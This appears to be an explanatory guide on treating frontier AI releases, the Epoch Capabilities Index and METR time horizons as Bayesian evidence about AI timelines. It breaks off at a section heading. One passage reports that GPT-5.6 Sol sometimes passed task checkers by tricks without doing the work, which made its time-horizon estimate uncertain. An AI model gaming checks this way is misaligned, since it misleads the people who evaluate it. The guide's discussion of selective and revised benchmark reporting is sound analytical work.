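# How to read new AI model releases and scaling results as evidence about timelines

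## What a model release can tell a forecaster

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. One forecaster might put a 10% chance on arrival by 2030, 50% by 2042 and 15% on it never happening. These numbers are invented, but their shape is typical. People mostly quote the median, but two forecasters with the same median can disagree sharply about how likely arrival is in the next five years.

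Nobody can observe transformative AI before it happens, so forecasters often ask about something narrower, such as when AI systems will match professionals at most desk work or do AI research unaided. People have used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for several of these milestones at once. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* included the words "Now in the AGI era" in its headline. That phrase alone is no reason to change a timeline, because it doesn't specify which definition of AGI the model has met.

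A frontier release, the public launch of a model at or near the best capability then available, shows a forecaster which tasks a machine can do, how reliably and at what price. Comparing the model with its predecessor also gives a rate of change. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates that launch to 3 September, and TecAdmin (2026), a technical website, dates the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, 75 days later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model scores 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. These are the developer's own figures. If they are accurate, the fall in cost, which a forecaster who tracks only scores would miss, is at least as interesting as the gain in score.

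Releases also give evidence about which training methods still produce gains. This evidence is the hardest to extract and probably matters most for long-range forecasts, because a forecast for 2035 depends on how much developers will be able to improve models with more computing power. If recent gains came from a method that can make use of ten times more computing power, the trend can continue. If the method is nearly exhausted, the trend will continue only if developers find a replacement, which they may not. Reading a release this way requires knowing the stages in which a model is developed.

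### How developers build a current model

Pretraining comes first. A developer gathers a very large body of text, nowadays including code, images and audio, and splits it into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. A neural network (in effect a function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters) takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The pretraining loss is the network's average error on text kept out of training. Developers can use more compute in pretraining by enlarging the network or by running it over more data. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict how far the loss will fall as a result.

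Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers seldom sell the base models behind their best systems, so outsiders mostly see the effects of pretraining combined with those of whatever came after it.

One visible trace is the knowledge cutoff, the date when the model's training data ends. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's forum, gives 30 April 2026, about four months before launch. TecAdmin lists 18 May for GPT-6.2 Astra, six months before its launch. A release therefore gives a somewhat dated picture of what a laboratory can do. The two cutoffs are only 18 days apart, while the launches are 75 days apart. This weakly suggests that much of the difference between the models came from later stages of training, though a developer can pretrain again on nearly the same data.

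After pretraining, the developer turns the base model into a usable assistant by training it on examples of good answers and on human judgements about which of two answers is better. The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a programming job, the checker marks which ones succeeded, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more probable. "RL scaling" means using more compute at this stage, which can go into more tasks, more attempts per task and longer attempts.

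Models with this training tend to write out long working before they answer, trying an approach, finding an error and starting again. This takes additional compute at inference time, when somebody uses the finished model, and users can now choose how much. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list four "thinking levels" for two of Google's newest models, and TecAdmin lists five settings for GPT-6.2 Astra, from low to max. Paying much more can bring little visible gain. On CursorBench, a coding test, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a score of 70% at $8.23 per task and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at its maximum reasoning setting, 70.5% at $17.32. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs recur with every query, so a capability that exists only at the highest setting may stay too expensive for wide use until prices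 fall.

A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools and memory and sets how many attempts it gets. It can multiply inference compute by running many copies of a model together. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes engineering work over several days in which the model coordinated hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand. A score from such a run reflects both the model and the harness.

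The released product may also differ from the underlying model. Anthropic reroutes many cybersecurity and biology queries from Fable 5.2 to less capable models, and it offers the same underlying model with fewer safeguards to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5.2. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, a difference too small to matter. In cybersecurity, the safeguards block most tasks, so the public product would be a poor guide to what the laboratory's model can do.

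Developers also find ways to reach the same capability with less compute at each of these stages. Forecasters call this algorithmic gain, and they call physical training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain "effective compute". Some releases differ from their predecessors mainly at one stage and are unusually informative about it, but most change several things together. Fox Business quotes a description of GPT-6 Astra as "built on advances across pre-training", which identifies a stage but not how much of the improvement came from it.

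### Two yardsticks

A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of them, so comparing models over several years requires a measure that outlasts any single benchmark.

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The method assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. It takes a model's expected score on a benchmark to be σ(a(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and fits C, D and a to all the known results. Two models can share a scale even if they have no benchmarks in common, provided that other models' results link their benchmarks. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences in ECI are meaningful.

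A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do unaided. METR collects tasks that take people from a few seconds to many hours, fits a curve to the model's success rate against those times, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

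A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, so interpreting it requires knowing how METR sets the human times. David Rein, a co-author of the method, explained this in episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research. METR recruits people with reasonable expertise in the task, counts only their successful attempts, and takes the geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For attempts of 30 minutes and two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes. For some tasks, METR has no human attempts and estimates the time.

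The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that measuring tasks by length leaves out difficulty. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people can do the second. Rein answered that METR wants to factor expertise out. He said models could already answer questions that few humans could, but failed at mundane jobs with many steps. Task length seemed to him closer to that missing ability, though he called the matter open. His answer is reasonable, within limits, but it means that a model's horizon and its score on a test of very hard questions can move separately. Rein also accepted as legitimate the worry that METR's tasks make models look more capable than they are, since most come from software, cybersecurity and machine learning, where developers concentrate their work. A two-hour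 horizon in software therefore doesn't imply a two-hour horizon in legal or laboratory work.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

To turn an observation into a change of forecast, forecasters use Bayesian updating. The rule is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before an observation, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another.

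Suppose a bus normally comes every 20 minutes, but today the company may be running a reduced timetable with one every hour. A passenger thinks there is a 20% chance of the reduced timetable, which is odds of 1 to 4. She arrives at a random moment and waits 15 minutes without seeing a bus. The probability of that is 45/60, or 75%, under the reduced timetable and 5/20, or 25%, under the normal one. The likelihood ratio is 75/25 = 3, so the posterior odds are 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, and the probability of a reduced timetable rises from 20% to 3/7, or about 43%.

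If she had looked up after only two minutes, the probabilities would have been 58/60 and 18/20, a ratio of about 1.07, and her 20% would have become 21%. An empty road after two minutes is likely either way, so it should barely change her estimate, however impatient she feels.

Model releases work the same way. An impressive launch that was nearly as probable under long timelines as under short ones has a ratio near 1. Since a timeline spreads over many dates, the forecaster applies the rule to each stretch of years, multiplying its probability by how likely the release would be if transformative AI were to arrive then, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The arithmetic is easy, but the forecaster has to estimate the probabilities of the release, whereas the passenger could read both of hers off a timetable. Most of the disagreement about any given release is about those estimates.

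### Releases that recur

Several of the models below have more than one date, because developers now often show results or give a few partners access well before general release. The earlier date is closer to when the capability existed, and the later one is closer to when it could affect the economy. A forecaster can use either to measure a trend, as long as they use the same type of date for every model.

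- GPT-4, March 2023: OpenAI's successor to GPT-3.5, able to take images as well as text as input.
- o1, September 2024 as a preview and December 2024 in full: OpenAI's first release of a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering.
- o3, first results in December 2024, release in April 2025: the next large step in that line, able to use tools such as web search in the middle of its reasoning.
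- GPT-4.5, February 2025: OpenAI's largest model up to then, a scaling-up of pretraining without o1's reasoning step.
- GPT-5, August 2025: 9to5Mac gives 7 August as the launch date and names automatic routing between quick answers and deeper reasoning as the defining feature.
- Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: Anthropic shared it with selected partners, Apple and NVIDIA among them, so that they could harden their software against AI cyberattacks, as Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* recounts.
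- GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: OpenAI's first model with what it rates as critical cybersecurity capability, according to Constellation Research. OpenAI also announced advances in computer use, software engineering and science, and released the model in phases.
- Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026: Goel, in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, reports output up to 30% faster than that of Fable 5.1, a lower price and stronger coding and research skills, all on Anthropic's account.
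- Gemini 4, October and November 2026: TecAdmin dates the first of Google's four models, Argon, to 13 October. Google Cloud's own entries give 10 November for Carbon (the most complex tasks), 12 November for Hydrogen (speed and everyday work) and 18 November for Neon (coding and multistep reasoning at low latency). Carbon had gone to selected cybersecurity companies in late October, as Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* notes.
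- GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026: better results with fewer output tokens, by OpenAI's account. It is also the company's first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the capacity to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

### The order of work

1. Before the release, write down what the existing trend predicts for it, with a margin of error.
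2. After the launch, check the developer's claims against independent evaluations as they appear.
3. Allow for what the laboratory has published and what it has withheld.
4. Look at pretraining: how to read a large run that disappoints, and what any published loss figures add.
5. Look at reasoning and reinforcement learning, and ask how much of a jump came from there.
6. Separate the effect of scale from algorithmic gains.
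7. Test any claim that progress has hit a wall against the results of the earlier steps.
8. Read video generators and interactive world models (models that predict how a scene will change in response to actions) on their own terms, since neither yardstick was built for them.
9. Settle on a likelihood ratio for the release as a whole, and only then move the forecast.

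## Write down what the trend predicts before the release

When a developer launches a model, it chooses what to compare it with, usually its own previous model or a rival's. A forecaster needs to compare the model's score with the score expected if progress had continued at its recent pace. It is best to work out that expected score before launch day, because afterwards people tend to remember having expected whatever happened.

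For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) the sum is simple:

expected score = score of an earlier model + points per year × years between the two releases

The earlier model used for the prediction should have held the record when it came out. GPT-5.5 Pro did when it was released on 23 April 2026, with a score of about 162 in Epoch AI's data. GPT-6 Astra followed 4.4 months later, on 3 September. At Epoch's estimated rate of 15 points a year, based on data up to December 2025, GPT-6 Astra would score 162 + 15 × 4.4/12 = 167.5. Its actual score was 167, according to Epoch's September 2026 page on the model.

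The close match is partly luck. Claude Fable 5 took the record in June with 162.5, and adding Epoch's newer estimate of 14 points a year to that score gives a forecast of only 165.8. A forecast from any single model will be off if that model happened to score above or below the trend. Fitting a line through all the record-setting models since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, mostly avoids this problem. Epoch's line was at 165.3 on Astra's launch day, so Astra scored 1.7 points above the trend, which puts it about six weeks ahead.

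Whether six weeks is a lot depends on how far models normally fall from the trend line. To get a range, Epoch refits the line to 500 resampled versions of its data and adds the scatter of past models around each line. For 3 September, the 90% range ran from 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch used data from 1 September, two days before the launch, so this was a real forecast, and Astra landed well inside it. The range is nearly nine points wide, which is more than seven months of progress, so one ECI score can reveal only a large departure from the trend.

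The table sets several releases against the line. For dates that fall between Epoch's weekly values, the figures are interpolations.

| Model and release date | Trend | 90% range | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 150.1 | 147.4–153.5 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | 160.1 | 157.2–164.8 | 161.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July 2026 | 163.1 | 160.0–168.3 | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | 163.7 | 160.5–169.0 | 161.6 |
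| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 | 167 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 | forecast only |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | 168.2 | 164.6–174.3 | forecast only |

A forecaster who starts from GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 would expect GPT-6.2 Astra to score 169.9 rather than 168.2. A score of 170 would therefore be ordinary progress, even if the coverage is enthusiastic. A score of 165 would also be within the range, but it would be lower than GPT-6 Astra's.

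That oddity comes from how Epoch builds the line. Epoch fits it only to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, so the range applies to the next model that sets a record. A forecaster who doesn't know whether a model will do that should predict a lower score, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were both major releases that scored about two points below the line. It also matters which version the forecast is for, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro came out on the same day with scores of 158.7 and 161.7, a gap equal to two and a half months of progress on the trend.

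Epoch explains that new results can also change the scores of older models whose own data haven't changed. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.1 in the September data, a difference of about half of Astra's lead over the line. A forecaster should therefore save the table along with the forecast.

All these ranges assume that the trend stays linear, but trends sometimes change. Models without a reasoning stage had been gaining 6 points a year, and the line Epoch later fitted to them was at 134.3 in December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version of o1. The top of the range was 139.2, and o1 scored 142.7. No scored model in the table missed by nearly as much.

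### Version numbers and benchmark points

Version numbers are marketing decisions and poor predictors of how much a model will improve. The ECI rose 2.9 points from o3 to GPT-5, despite the new name and whole new number, but it rose 6.6 points in the roughly four and a half months between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

Gains on a single benchmark can also mislead because the same gain is worth fewer ECI points on a steeper benchmark. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* calls Claude Fable 5.2 a "significant generational step forward" over Fable 5.1 and lists a rise from 56.3% to 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a coding test. Undoing the S-curve in the ECI's formula at both scores gives a rise of 0.59 in a × C, the benchmark's steepness times the model's capability. With illustrative steepness values of 0.2 and 0.1 per point, capability would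 have risen by about 3 and 6 points respectively. Anthropic released the two models ten weeks apart, and the trend predicts a rise of about 2.6 points over that time, so a jump of almost 14 percentage points on a steep benchmark may be roughly in line with the trend.

### Has the trend itself sped up?

The forecast depends on the rate of progress, which in turn depends on the curve that best describes the past. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight candidates, including a single straight line, quadratic and exponential curves, and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. Another candidate used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models.

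A flexible curve can always fit old data closely, so Epoch judged each candidate curve by how well it predicted data it had not been fitted to. Epoch fitted each curve to only the earliest models, measured its errors on later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. The main criterion, which Epoch chose in advance, was the error over the following six months.

Epoch did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (on which a constant doubling time makes a straight line), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Progress had clearly accelerated on the first three. The pair of lines did best overall, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and then growth two to three times as fast as before. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual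 measures, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. This matters for long forecasts because curves that fit 2026 about equally well can be very far apart by 2030.

A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 results best. Epoch's tentative explanation is that developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on setups like this one, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch also had only a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the rate of progress.

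Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models but admits that several things changed within the same few months: developers put more reinforcement learning into training, and models used more compute on each answer. The timing doesn't fit perfectly either. Epoch's earlier analysis dated a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI previewed o1, and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October.

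A sceptic can object that the three accelerating measures amount to one piece of evidence. They cover largely the same models, and all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked and developers focus their reinforcement learning. If that training raised scores on checkable tasks much more than it raised ability elsewhere, all three measures would accelerate together, and a forecaster would mistake one narrow effect for three confirmations. If each measure had a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 in favour of general acceleration, the combined ratio would be 27 to 1 if they were independent, but only 3 to 1 if they all repeated the same finding.

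Epoch concedes much of this, noting that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. To address one possible artefact, the growing frequency of releases, it repeated the analysis with scores interpolated daily, and its broad conclusions held. The acceleration in coding and mathematics therefore looks real. It is much less certain that AI in general sped up by a similar factor, and the WeirdML result, though limited, is evidence against it.

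### Error bars on the time horizon

Predictions for METR's time horizon use doublings instead of points, and they depend heavily on the doubling time chosen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The first multiplies the horizon by 17 in a year, and the second by less than 4. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are near four months, which would multiply the horizon by about 8 in a year. The ECI provides a rough cross-check. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months.

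Individual estimates are even less certain than the trend. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR put the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. The upper limit was more than 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from limited test data. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Whether a forecaster saw a record or very little change would therefore have depended on which success rate they had written a prediction for.

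Claude Opus 4.6 came next, in February 2026, with an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval from about 5 to 66. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, the data could not distinguish a model at one point on the trend from one 15 months further along. The intervals widen because METR has few very long tasks. Once a model completes most of the tasks, the point where its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond nearly all the data, and a few successes or failures move the estimate by many hours. In May 2026 METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than the separate intervals suggest, because both models are tested on the same tasks and some of the error cancels.

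Cheating also complicated the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model cheats when it passes a task's checker by some trick without doing the work. METR's June estimate of the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored such attempts. The lowest figure comes from counting them as failures and the highest from counting them as successes. Those two figures are more than four doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. The model's ECI score was two points below the trend, so it does not support the highest estimate.

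A usable prediction for the time horizon specifies the success rate, the version of the task suite and how cheating is handled. It should treat any result above 16 hours only as beyond the end of the scale. Fitting a doubling time to a figure of 71 hours would give a precise number with almost no evidence to support it.

### Faulty tasks and revised indices

Benchmarks can also reach a ceiling because some of their tasks are broken. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects, was long the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of these problems (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly might still have scored no more than about 84%.

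The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which pushes scores up. Near the top, a gain may reflect memorization more than skill, and a flat score may reflect the faulty tests. Auditors have also found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. It makes no sense to extrapolate a trend towards 100% on such a test, and a model that stalls at 85% may still be improving at programming.

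Composite indices can also change after a forecaster has written a prediction. When GPT-6 Astra launched, it scored 61 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, the company revised the index four days later, dropping a saturated science test and adding new tests, and the scores became 55 and 57. A second revision three days later put both at 53, though neither model had changed. Each revision may well have improved the index, since the company also raised the share of hidden test questions from 20% to 45%, but a prediction written for the first version cannot be checked against the third.

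### GPT-5 in August 2025

The reception of GPT-5 shows how much the comparison matters. OpenAI launched it on 7 August 2025, almost 29 months after GPT-4. GPT-4 had been a large step up from GPT-3.5, and many people expected the next whole version number to bring another large step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, encouraged them by likening GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD. On launch day, the system that chose between quick and deeper reasoning for each question malfunctioned, and Altman conceded that this had made the model seem less capable than it was.

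Within days, commentators judged that AI had reached a plateau. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote an essay in *The New Yorker* headlined *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

METR's measurements gave little support to either the hopes or the disappointment. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, against about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released 113 days earlier. A forecaster starting from o3 would have expected about 2 hours 10 minutes under the long-run doubling time of seven months, and about 2 hours 50 minutes under the faster doubling time of four months. The estimate for GPT-5 fell between the two, and METR's interval, from roughly one hour to four and a half hours, contained both. The result was therefore consistent with both trends and could not settle which was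 right.

The ECI did not exist yet when GPT-5 was released, but Epoch's later scores allow the same check. GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher than GPT-4, which has 126.2, and 2.9 points higher than o3. The first gain looks far more significant, but it took 877 days, while the second took 113. The pace was nearly the same, at 9.9 and 9.5 points per year.

The difference was that people had already seen most of the gain. By April 2025 o3 had delivered about 88% of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and most of the public credited none of it to "GPT-5". The model's name also suggested a far larger training run than its predecessors', though GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. And because o3 had come in 1.3 points above the trend line, a model exactly on the line was bound to look like a small step after it. GPT-5's closeness to the line, at 150.0 against 150.1, is weaker evidence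 than it looks, since Epoch used GPT-5 itself to fit the line. Extrapolating from o3 at 14 points a year avoids this flaw and would have predicted 151.4. GPT-5 fell slightly short of that, well within the usual scatter.

Two months after the launch, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, cited a rise in the horizon from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August, a doubling roughly every four and a half months. They judged continued improvement more likely than a plateau, partly because the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs, which suggested to them that developers had more techniques to find. The measured trend supports their conclusion well. Their argument about undiscovered techniques is weaker, because finding one successful method doesn't show that there are others to find.

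The following months matched the trend. By June 2026, ten months after GPT-5, Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5 on the ECI. That is 12.5 points above GPT-5, a rate of about 15 points a year. Someone who complained in August 2025 that GPT-5's everyday answers were hardly better than o3's may still have been right, since the ECI doesn't measure that. But it was a mistake to treat the small gain from o3 to GPT-5, over 113 days, as a forecast for the following years.

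## Check launch-day claims against later independent results

Forecasters need scores to check the predictions they wrote before a release, and on launch day most scores come from the developer. Independent evaluations often give different numbers, usually because the tests measured slightly different things and seldom because anyone made up a result. A forecaster who knows how the tests differed can often work out which number to use.

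### How one model gets several scores

To produce a benchmark score, a developer has to make a series of decisions, and each can change the result.

1. **Version of the model.** The developer may test an internal version that customers never get, or one that it goes on adjusting before launch.
2. **Problems.** Many benchmarks have public and private parts, or older and newer editions, and these can differ in difficulty.
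3. **Training data.** The model may have met the problems or their answers in training.
4. **Harness.** The same model can score higher with better tools or a longer memory.
5. **Inference compute and attempts.** A model that solves 40% of problems at the first attempt would solve 92% if it had five independent attempts and any success counted. Real attempts tend to repeat the same errors, so the actual gain is smaller.
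6. **Marking.** A half-finished task can earn half the credit or none.
7. **Publication.** The developer chooses which benchmarks to show, and often which of several runs.

Developers disclose some of this in footnotes. OpenAI noted in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model's scores were the highest it achieved at any effort level, so someone who uses it at a fixed setting should expect slightly worse results.

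Published figures can also change after the launch. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of that announcement. The model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% about three hours later and 4.2% again by the next evening. OpenAI also changed the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the reported improvement went from about threefold to nearly fivefold and back. The listed score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. A few edits favoured Anthropic, raising its models' scores on a healthcare test by one or two points.

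OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, harness and run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, found late changes unsurprising but wanted companies to explain them. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical. They pointed out that developers can rerun a test under different conditions until the number improves, and that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. The archived copies don't show whether OpenAI was correcting errors or looking for better numbers. Either way, a lead of two or three points in a launch table is too small to show that one model is better than another.

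### o3 in December 2024 and April 2025

Several of these causes operated at once with OpenAI's o3. OpenAI previewed the model in December 2024 and claimed a score of over 25% on FrontierMath. It released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, published its own results (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch's figure was about 10%.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* gives several possible reasons why Epoch's score for o3 was lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used more compute, and its figure may have come from an edition of the test with 180 problems, while Epoch used a later one with 290. The released o3 was also a different model from the preview, and OpenAI had tuned it for speed and everyday use.

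The larger problem set can't explain the whole gap, at least if it contains the smaller one. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. A model that solved those 45 and none of the added problems would still score 15.5% on the full 290. Epoch's 10% corresponds to about 29 solved, so the o3 that Epoch tested must have failed at least 16 problems that OpenAI's version had solved. Differences in compute, the harness or the model itself must explain those failures.

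Another complication was that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems and that Epoch hadn't communicated this clearly enough. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but not to a hold-out set. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but an outsider could rule that out only by testing on problems the company had never seen.

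OpenAI later used fresh problems itself. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the models might have seen the older vulnerabilities in training, it also built an internal version from June to August 2026. According to Forlini, the first copy of the launch announcement gave GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5% on that version. Later copies gave 11.5%, from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell, and the company said it was looking into restoring the lower figure. A drop from 78.5% to either figure could mean that the model had memorized much of the public test or that the new vulnerabilities were much harder, and the scores alone can't show which.

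The other well-known o3 gap was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, evaluated the December preview. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports 75.7% within the leaderboard's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. In April the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

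All four scores are independent, and there is no reason to doubt any of them, but they describe different models. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 wasn't the model previewed in December and that customers couldn't get the preview's level of compute. It also said that it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but hadn't directly trained the released version on the puzzles. Training on the public portion is legitimate, since ARC Prize scores models on separate, semi-private puzzles, but it probably helped the preview's score.

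At its high-effort setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as failures would lower the score to about 30%. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard because o3 had returned too few answers. The 82% was also misleading because the puzzles o3 answered tended to be the easier ones.

A forecaster can still learn something from a preview that customers can't reproduce. The December scores showed what OpenAI could achieve when cost was hardly a constraint. They also showed that using 172 times as much compute, or about 7.4 doublings, added only roughly 1.6 points per doubling. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was scoring 98.5% on the same benchmark at 17 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize results in the newsletter thezvi. The preview was therefore an early sign of an ability that later became cheap.

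### Llama 4 and the best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now simply Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores on which only differences matter:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is A's score minus B's. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points only about 52%.

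In spring 2025 Meta publicized an Arena result for an experimental variant of its new model, Llama 4. *Nobody's Perfect*, an article on the technology site Techstrong, reports that Meta admitted promoting scores from a different version from the one developers could use. Meta denied artificially boosting its results, according to Forlini, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said it had "fudged" them.

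Meta had also tried many variants before choosing one. Arena let favoured providers test several variants in private and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on records of about two million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It also uses a random sample of votes, collected from the site in the first three months of 2025, to identify models that companies were testing anonymously. The sample included 27 such models from Meta just before the Llama 4 release and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

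Publishing only the highest of N variants' scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. Each measured score is the model's true score plus some luck, because only a limited number of people vote, and the highest score tends to be a lucky one. In symbols, E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s₁] whenever N is at least 2 and the scores vary at all.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high by luck alone. Two slightly different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Part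 of such a gap may reflect a real difference in quality, in which case choosing the higher scorer gives the company a better model, but the public doesn't benefit if the company then releases a different one.

Several of the study's researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they couldn't work out how much Meta gained. They also simulated the effect, but the paper gives inconsistent sizes for it, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on the simulation and is the strongest evidence that the problem exists.

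Companies could also collect the prompts that Arena users sent to their models and train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Answering the kinds of prompts Arena users send is a real but narrow skill, so a forecaster would be wrong to read the rise as general progress.

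### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

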